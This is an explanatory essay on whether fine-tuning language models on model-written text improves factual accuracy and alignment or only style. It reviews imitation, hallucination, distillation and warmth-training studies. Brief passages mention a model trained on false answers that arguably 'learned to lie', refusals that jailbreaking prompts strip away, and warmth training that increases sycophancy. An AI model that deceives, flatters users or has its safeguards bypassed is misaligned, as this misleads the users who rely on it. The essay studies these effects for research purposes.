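# Does training on model-written text make language models more factual and better aligned, or only more fluent?

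## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. People wrote nearly all of that text at first, but developers now also use synthetic data, which is training text that a language model has written from memory, from a source document or by revising other text. One reason is that the supply of good human text is nearing its limits, according to estimates cited by Li, Sun and Deng (2026) in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Another is that ordinary web pages contain little of the explicit reasoning that developers want models to produce. Developers now use synthetic text in every phase of training, according to *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a purely synthetic training corpus. The model that writes the text is the teacher and the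 model that trains on it is the student, though one model can be both.

Suppose a developer trains a weaker model on 50,000 answers from a strong assistant, a collection called imitation data. The weaker model's answers then read much better. They are orderly, complete and confident in tone. The question is whether the model has learned anything beyond this style. A reader who doesn't already know the subject can't tell from the answers alone, and early experiments with ChatGPT's answers suggested that models trained on them mostly picked up the style.

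The same doubt applies to alignment, the degree to which a model acts on the values its developers intend, including in new situations and when other incentives conflict with those values. A student trained on thousands of principled refusals may keep to the principle under pressure, or it may only produce refusals that sound principled.

### How a model learns from text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_H$. The probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the whole answer is a product of one probability per token:

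$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_\theta(y_h\mid y_1,\dots,y_{h-1},x)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed text more probable, which means lowering the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi_\theta(y_h\mid y_1,\dots,y_{h-1},x)$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a token given 0.99 adds about 0.01. Plain documents have no prompt, so $x$ is empty.

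This expression has no term for truth. If the training text gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to "Sydney". The loss also falls when the model learns that such answers open with a friendly sentence followed by a list. A developer therefore can't tell from a lower loss whether the model's facts improved or only its style.

Many developers then train on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as better. The mark records a preference rating, which can come from a person or from an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares answers). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced a widely used method for this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For each answer $y$, the method compares two log-probabilities:

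$$g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss then depends on the gap between the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually a copy from just before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The quantity $g(y)$ is positive if an answer has become more probable since the stage began and negative if it has become less probable. At the start, $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is again about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability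 relative to the other, and the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly have the most influence on training.

The only evidence about quality in this formula is which answer is labelled $w$. Training therefore favours correctness if the rater chose that answer because it was correct, but length if the rater couldn't check and chose the longer one.

Synthetic data can enter at any stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the stages for a family of models whose data is fully public. Pretraining, the long first stage on documents, uses as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources. Midtraining, a later stage on selected documents, uses another 100 billion and mixes synthetic questions, code and reasoning with web text. Training on a further 50 to 100 billion tokens extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model,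 which predicts text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning, on examples of desired answers or actions, comes last. In Olmo 3 this stage also includes preference pairs and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The boundaries between stages are a convention, though. *It's All Training* puts documents, instructions and reasoning into one synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens and drops the later stages.

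### New content, drawn-out knowledge, or style

Training on model-written text could teach a model content it lacked, such as a date or a rule that its developers want it to follow. It could instead draw out knowledge or dispositions that the model already had but seldom showed, so that a correct answer that used to appear once in twenty attempts now appears nearly every time. Or it could change only style, meaning features such as length, tone, use of lists and expressed confidence, which can vary while an answer's claims stay the same.

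Researchers have long argued about how much of fine-tuning is style. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment training only teaches it which formats to use with users. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues against this that reasoning keeps improving with more examples after formatting has settled. Part of the dispute is probably about what the words mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the original statement leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so supporters cite quite different kinds of evidence and critics supply their own meanings. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory.

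Changing a model's style can also draw out knowledge it already has, so the two effects overlap. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes how a stylistic change, such as beginning an answer with "To find", can lead a model to work step by step and reach a correct result that it missed when answering more bluntly. A workable test is whether the base model could already reach the answer with a better prompt or many attempts. If so, training drew the answer out rather than adding something new. The test is imperfect because nobody can try every prompt.

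Judging whether training makes a model more factual takes at least two numbers. Factual accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Factual precision is the share of the answers or claims it gives that are correct. The two differ when a model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. Its accuracy is 45% and its precision is 75%. If it then guesses at the other 40 and gets 4 right, its accuracy rises to 49% and its precision drops to 49%. The 36 wrong guesses are hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims stated as fact. Measured by correct answers alone, the model would appear to have improved. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a confident response need not be factually correct, so a confident tone does not help to separate right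 answers from wrong ones.

### What "more human" can mean

When people call a model's answers more human, they may mean that readers prefer them, that readers or detection software mistake them for a person's work, or that the text is statistically close to human writing. Strictly speaking, only the last two are human-likeness, because a reader can prefer an answer that is obviously a machine's.

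Raters may prefer an answer that is false, because a rater who can't check a claim has to go by how the answer reads. Text that passes for human writing can also be false, since people make mistakes, bluff and lie.

Statistical closeness is less obvious, because one might expect a model that closely fits accurate text to be accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that it need not be, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof turns the model into a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Generating only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid ones from errors, and the two error rates obey

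$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after pretraining.

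No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, for example, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a model is terrible at predicting human text. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), notes that training after the first stage can reduce hallucination while making the model less well calibrated. So the aim of matching human text can conflict with the aim of stating only truths.

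Statistical closeness to human text is also different from alignment. Human text comes from people with all sorts of goals, and Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. Developers want a model to be aware of the misconception but not to assert it half of the time, which is roughly what statistical closeness would require.

### Where new information could come from

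A student can gain only what the process behind its training text contains. Li and colleagues make this precise with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $X$ be whatever the model should get right, $Z_t$ the model before a round of training and $Z_{t+1}$ the model after it. If the model writes its own training text and nothing else enters, then everything in the text derives from $Z_t$ and chance, and a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

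$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\leq I(X;Z_t)$$

Now let some outside signal $S$ shape the text or select from it. The limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\leq I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The added term is the information about $X$ that $S$ carries and the model lacks. It is an upper limit, and a student may well end up below it. Still, it shows what to look for in any synthetic dataset, namely the information that the process added.

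Training on model-written text may also introduce a stronger teacher, the model that wrote the text. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) shows that synthetic samples add no statistical information for someone who already has the data behind the generator. It treats recipients who never had that data as a separate case, and a weaker student model is in that position. The student can gain from what the teacher learned, but it can also pick up the teacher's errors and mannerisms.

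In grounded generation, the generator writes from a supplied document rather than from memory, so the document can add facts that neither the generator nor the student had. For Olmo 3, a model wrote reading-comprehension questions and answers from Wikipedia passages. Grounding doesn't by itself teach the student to admit ignorance. If every training question has a confident, well-sourced answer, the student learns to always answer. *It's All Training* therefore aimed to devote a fifth of the rows in the main question-answering part of its corpus to refusals, corrections or hedges.

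A checker adds information by rejecting errors, as when a Python program throws out reasoning that ends in a wrong result. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, but Li and colleagues argue that this bit is useful because it concerns correctness and ignores wording. If $M$ answers are equally acceptable, copying one reference answer takes up to $\log_2 M$ further bits (ten bits for 1,024 answers), all of them about which acceptable answer to give. They also think that a model first learns whichever pattern is easiest to exploit, so if the correct examples also happen to be the long ones, it may learn length before correctness. They concede that this claim rests on observation and doesn't follow from their theorem.

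Written rules can be an outside signal even when a single model drafts, criticises and revises the text. What information they add depends on the $X$ in the formula. A list of principles can carry information about how developers want a model to behave but none about birthdays or the capital of Australia, so improvements in behaviour and factual accuracy need separate evidence.

Labels such as "self-improvement" are a poor guide here. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement even if it uses outside teachers, verifiers or critics, as long as it runs without continuous human supervision.

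### What a model can gain from its own output

With no teacher, document, checker or rules, the next-token loss has nowhere to push. A model already predicts its own text as well as possible, so over a large unselected sample the adjustments to its parameters cancel out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0$$

A finite sample contains some noise, and over many rounds of training the noise tends to make the model worse, as rare patterns drop out and errors compound.

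Yet a model's own output can help without adding information about the world. Developers often change the randomness of sampling, or generate text with a prompt that they leave out in training, and either change can make training push the model in a consistent direction. Selection by the model itself can also do this, an effect that Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call sharpening. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be intractable. So it samples many answers and trains on the one it scores highest, which teaches it to produce in one attempt what previously took many. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, study training without prompts or selection, and propose that it can amplify abilities left over from pretraining if the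 text suits the model being trained.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The data processing inequality ignores limits on computation, but real learners have such limits, and computation can create usable information for them. Their example is AlphaZero, which trained on no human games and became superhuman from the rules and self-play, so saying it learned nothing "is clearly missing the mark". This seems right, but computation helps much more with some subjects than with others. A model may work out a proof it had never stored, but no amount of computation will give it a stranger's birthday.

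### What a fair test needs

The comparison has to start from the same base model, because differences in size or earlier training can be mistaken for effects of the data. Token counts have to match, because more training of almost any kind may help. A control model must be trained on other text, to show whether any improvement comes from the synthetic data or just from further training. Alemohammad and colleagues give each version of a model about 5 million tokens, either synthetic or from a public corpus, and remove passages that overlap with the test questions.

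A control model also has to be able to answer in the test's format. *It's All Training* compares its main model with two that differ from it only in pretraining data. Those two were trained on human documents and at first couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so they needed brief fine-tuning on the format before their scores were a useful measure of knowledge.

The last test is a held-out one, on facts, rules or situations that were absent from the training text. If a student model trained on documents about a thousand drugs can answer newly worded questions about those drugs, it has learned their content. Testing whether it has become more truthful in general requires questions about other drugs, including some it has no way of knowing about.

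## Models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023 several research groups released open models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, that they had fine-tuned on answers from OpenAI's proprietary models. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If such claims were right, anyone with a modest budget could copy a leading assistant by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies. The models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still worth describing in detail because it showed a clear gap between ratings and accuracy.

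*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* describes fine-tuning three base models on ChatGPT's answers: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users posted on ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. The experiments used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The researchers computed the loss only on ChatGPT's side of each conversation, so the models learned to produce the assistant's words and not the users'.

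About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts. Workers saw ChatGPT's answer beside a student's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. They judged about 70% of the student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings, when it was used as a judge, followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to improve them.

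Training on the broad dataset did not, however, improve scores on benchmarks with fixed correct answers. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge of the kind found in Wikipedia, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. There was also no improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, or on HumanEval, a test of programming.

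Gudibande and colleagues explained the ratings by measuring style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also produced a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer sampled from ChatGPT. The authoritative tone came sooner, with GPT-4 finding it in 57% of LLaMA's outputs before training and 99% after 20 million tokens. In one example, a user asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's answer was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

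The fall on Natural Questions probably overstates how much the students lost. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly, and a model trained to chat may give the right name within a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks in this way. They are also inconsistent about whether the prompt contained three worked examples or none, which affects how easily a model trained to chat would switch to short answers. But MMLU only requires choosing among options, so scores there should have risen if the students had absorbed much of ChatGPT's knowledge. They did not rise, which makes the lack of any gain better established than the size of the loss.

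### Narrower data and less toxic answers

Two of this study's results don't fit well with its common summary, "style, not content." In the first, the researchers gave ChatGPT a few short factual questions with answers and asked for more like them, until they had 6,000. They then trained LLaMA models on this narrow set. On Natural Questions, the smaller model scored 22%, and the larger rose from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. Training on a far larger dataset had lowered the larger model's score.

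I think facts the students learned from ChatGPT explain at most a small part of the result, since 6,000 short answers can cover only a little of what such a benchmark tests, unless ChatGPT happened to generate questions close to the test set.

More likely, the narrow data taught the models to give short, direct answers from what LLaMA had already stored. That would be drawn-out knowledge, as defined above. It would also mean that some of the chatty student models' apparent gaps in knowledge came from the format of their answers.

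The students were also much less toxic than their base models, and more imitation data reduced toxicity further. The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a language model into offensive continuations, and an automatic scorer rated what the models wrote. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop in toxicity to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does.

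Less toxic text is a real change in behaviour that benefits users whatever its cause. Whether it amounts to alignment depends on how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and asking it to continue offensive text openings is a poor test of that. *LIMA* provides limited evidence. Its training data contained only 13 examples of a harmful or hostile request paired with a carefully written refusal or partial refusal. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 new sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused a plain request for a celebrity's address, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned what a refusal looks like and which requests usually get one. But thirty prompts are few, and the result is at best suggestive for models trained on thousands of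 ChatGPT's refusals.

How easily a refusal breaks also doesn't show whether it was copied. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* points out that jailbreaking prompts, which people write to get around a model's restrictions, can easily remove alignment that came from human feedback. ChatGPT's own refusals came from that kind of training. So the toxicity result is good evidence that imitation transfers a manner of refusing, but it doesn't show whether the imitating model learned anything deeper.

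### How a well-informed teacher can teach guessing

Suppose ChatGPT correctly answers that someone founded a small company in 1987, and this fact wasn't in LLaMA's training data. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the answer lowers the loss by raising the probability it assigns to "1987". LLaMA can do this by storing the fact, or by becoming more likely to name some year in response to any question of this type. Only the second change also lowers the loss on other questions.

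A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let $s$ stand for everything the student can tell about a question from its own knowledge. Two obscure companies may look identical to it, so they share the same $s$. If the student can't memorise the individual questions, its expected loss is smallest when

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid s)=P_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid s)$$

When a group of questions look alike to the student, it gives each answer as often as the teacher does across that group. If the teacher admits ignorance on 10% of them, the student learns to admit ignorance on 10% too, even if it knows none of the answers.

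A teacher model might know the answers to 90 of 100 questions and decline the other ten. Suppose a student model also declines ten questions but knows only 50 answers. Even if it can't answer any of the ten it declines, it must guess at 40 others, so about 56% of the answers it gives will be correct, plus any lucky guesses. If it declined all 50 questions it couldn't answer, it would get almost as many questions right, and every answer it gave would be correct.

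Gudibande and colleagues repeat this argument from earlier writers, including John Schulman of OpenAI, and add that developers may even want to avoid imitating better models. They did not test the argument. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions built from the database Wikidata.

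They first tested what the model already knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and from each prompt they collected the model's default answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. They grouped the rest by how reliably the model answered. The default answer was always right for 24% of all facts and sometimes right for 23%, and for the remaining 17% only random samples were ever right.

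They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size, each with a different share of facts the model didn't know. The training answers came from Wikidata, so these facts were new to the model but not deliberately false. The test questions were about other facts, so training could help only by changing how well the model used what it already knew. Because the fine-tuned models always gave an answer, they gave a false one whenever they lost a correct one.

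The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown examples and they had done almost no harm. By 50 passes it had learned them all. When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and even on test facts that the original model had always got right, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

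A simple formula fits the results across all the datasets:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, the same as the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. For types of question absent from training, the coefficient for unknown facts was still negative, at −3.0 instead of −8.3, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation.

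Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, and its precision, the share of those answers that were right, rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Accuracy over all the questions fell to about 36%, so the model must also have withheld some answers it would have got right. Precision also stopped falling with longer training.

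Other work fits the idea that models learn to guess. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions with answers much like those paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a later result that after a model learns new facts, it assigns more probability to the words in the answers it learned, even in irrelevant contexts. These findings are a reason to fine-tune a model only on facts it has already learned.

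It is uncertain how much of this explains the imitation models of 2023. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and very short answers, while ChatGPT's answers are paragraphs long and contain many claims. Gudibande and colleagues also trained for only one pass over the data, and in Gekhman and colleagues' later study, unknown facts did little harm until the model had seen them many times. The imitation models may have learned to answer as readily as ChatGPT without memorising much of the content of its answers.

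### When the teacher's answers are false

ChatGPT's answers also contain errors. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) measured the effect of increasing the share of false answers. He assembled about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming.

For each question, ChatGPT wrote a correct explanation for the right answer and a misleading explanation for a wrong one. For programming tasks, the false answer instead came from a different task. Cho then fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 models on versions of the dataset in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers were false.

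LLaMA 2 scored 57.5% on MMLU after training on correct answers. Its score fell to 54.4%, 52.7% and then 49.3% as the share of false answers rose to three quarters. When every answer was false, it scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. If a question has four options and the training answer is a random wrong one three times out of four, each option is equally likely to be the training answer, so the training answers give no information about which option is right. LLaMA 2 still got about half of MMLU right when three quarters of the answers were false, presumably by using knowledge from pretraining that the false data had not erased.

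Scoring below chance also requires knowledge, because a model can avoid the correct option more often than chance only if it can identify that option. Cho says the model learned to lie, and gives the example of its answer that humans live on the Sun because the Sun provides heat and light. A simpler explanation, which requires no intention to deceive, is that the model learned to choose a wrong option and justify it, a rule that fitted every example in its training data. Training on entirely false data barely affected scores on some tests of language and common sense. On HellaSwag, for example, LLaMA 2's score fell from 78.4% to 77.8%.

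Retraining the fully corrupted model on correct answers restored much, but not all, of its performance on most benchmarks. One version of Cho's paper calls restoration possible but incomplete, while the abstract of the published version describes the damage as "verging on irreversible". The benchmark results fit the milder wording better. Results with lower shares of false answers matter more for ordinary imitation data. With a quarter of the answers false, LLaMA 2's average over all the benchmarks fell by 1.2 points, so occasional errors by the teacher model probably do limited damage to what a student model already knows.

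### Whether fine-tuning teaches only a format

These experiments bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA*, that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and its format from fine-tuning. To support it, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles and wrote most of the others themselves. On 300 prompts, human raters judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. The raters also tended to prefer its answers to those of an Alpaca model of the same size, trained on 52,000 synthetic examples.

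That comparison suggests that a student model can become a pleasant assistant without much text from a stronger model. But the evidence was mainly preference ratings, and the imitation study had shown that a model can score well on those while getting facts wrong.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* shows that a model used as a judge can prefer the less accurate of two models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the *LIMA* examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the first copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the second copy's in 0.24%. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate copy, so its ratings did not reliably track accuracy in either direction.

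The same researchers varied the number of training examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within the first 100, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number grew into the thousands. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. This suggests that fine-tuning taught more than format, since performance should otherwise have levelled off once the format was right.

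Gekhman and colleagues compared models trained to answer factual questions, using equal numbers of facts in the same format. A model trained on facts that the original model had always got right scored 40.5% on the test, while one trained on facts it had sometimes got right scored 43.6%. The gap was largest on test facts that the original model had known unreliably, where the second model scored 69.9% and the first 60.1%. The format was identical, so it can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is practice at retrieving half-remembered facts. This counts against the hypothesis's claim about format but supports its claim about knowledge, because the better model was using facts it already had.

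*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to settle what the two sides disagree about. Let $\theta$ be a pretrained model, $T$ a task and $\delta$ a level of performance. The paper measures how much more information the model needs by the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\geq\delta\}$$

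The program may contain a prompt, a few changed parameters or some compressed training data. The hypothesis holds under this definition if many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the model is available. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers looked for programs that work, each of which gives an upper limit. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions.

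Supporters of the hypothesis can point to those programs of only kilobytes, but the comparison between stages of training also supports its critics. When a model had only been pretrained, reaching the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training, far shorter programs reached the same performance. The measure also counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, so a model may need thousands of examples to learn something that takes little space to write down. A short program can hold a way of working through a problem but not a thousand unrelated birthdays, which may be why fine-tuning improves reasoning more readily than it adds facts.

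### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that imitation did little for problem-solving, but that no longer holds in general. Since 2025, developers including DeepSeek and Qwen have released smaller models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, the long working that a stronger model writes out before it answers. This is called distillation. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods for making reasoning models, including distillation, consistently improve performance on formal tasks such as mathematics.

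A student model can reuse more from a reasoning trace than from a polished answer. The trace may show how to split a problem into parts, or how to check a result and start again after a mistake, and the same steps work on new problems. The traces also concentrate on a few types of task, and Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation works better on tasks that the data covers heavily. Base models have also improved a great deal since LLaMA, so traces may not account for all of the students' gains.

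Some of what models learn from fine-tuning on reasoning traces may still be form. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that for OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, examples showing only the required structure were enough for the fine-tuning stage, and reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. It is still a conjecture that this holds for larger models.

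To find out what happens to facts, Yao and colleagues compared released reasoning models with the models they came from, on two sets of questions to be answered from memory. TriviaQA has 17,944 general-knowledge questions, and SimpleQA has 4,326 much harder ones, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong. An LLM judge marked the answers. For the distilled models, the percentages of correct answers that Yao and colleagues report are:

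| Distilled model | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

All five models became less accurate on average across the two benchmarks, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The small LLaMA model lost the most, and two of the five improved on TriviaQA. Distillation thus seems to have reduced factual accuracy, though usually not by much.

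Four models trained with both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on traces became more accurate on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary assistant DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than distillation. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, one model trained this way, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Training for reasoning can therefore damage factual recall even when the model isn't copying a teacher.

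Yao and colleagues suggest that distilled models learn the outward form of reasoning without learning to use it to search their memory. As evidence, they report that on TriviaQA, 17.9% of a distilled model's wrong outputs involved returning repeatedly to the same flawed idea, compared with 5.8% for a model that had also had reinforcement learning. They also asked models each question ten times and measured the gap between how often the answers agreed and how often they were right. The average gap grew by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.015 for the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so agreement became a worse guide to correctness.

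The results of a further experiment are hard to trust. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and concluded that distilled models had partly lost their internal representation of uncertainty. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they report are identical to the same model's score on TriviaQA, which is the result a probe would get by labelling every answer as correct.

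The main comparison is also limited because Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, so the models differ in data and size as well as in method, as they acknowledge. For Qwen3-32B, they compared one model with its reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning while answering, not of training. They also report only the share of correct answers. A model that answers "I don't know", or runs out of space while still reasoning, loses accuracy without stating anything false, so a fall in accuracy need not mean an equal rise in hallucination.

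Results from 2026 partly fill that gap. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about terms and entities that do not exist, so any definition, date or place that a model supplies is a hallucination. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but did substantially worse when the question assumed that it did. This looks like the readiness to answer that imitation models showed in 2023, but the benchmark groups reasoning models together and does not isolate the effect of distillation. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but treats the question as still open for models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

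Longer reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. In *PhantomBench*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks a model's claims against a simulated world whose true state is known, found that GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and at its high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1% at the maximum setting, mostly because of questions about causes, where it rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. If the amount of reasoning matters this little, the higher rates in reasoning models more likely come from how developers trained them. To test whether the traces are responsible, researchers would need an experiment like Gekhman and colleagues', with one base model, facts sorted in advance into known and unknown, and control models trained on other text.

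## Models trained to sound warm or human

The imitation models of 2023 picked up ChatGPT's style as a side effect. Other researchers have changed a model's style on purpose, while trying to keep the content of the training answers fixed. If style and substance were separate, this training would not change a model's accuracy.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five existing assistants on warmer versions of ChatGPT's answers. The assistants were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion, and GPT-4o. The original 3,667 answers came from 1,617 ShareGPT conversations, and GPT-4o rewrote each one as if the user's closest friend were speaking. The prompt asked for empathy, reassurance, informal language and the word "we", and told GPT-4o to preserve every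 fact and add little length. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals before fine-tuning. *Nature* published a revised version with an extended control experiment, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

To measure the warmth of a text $t$, they used an older model, GPT-2, to compare two probabilities:

$$W(t)=\log P(t\mid\text{warm speaker})-\log P(t\mid\text{cold speaker})$$

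Phrases such as "My friend said" represented warm speakers, and phrases such as "The stranger said" represented cold ones. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' answers warmer.

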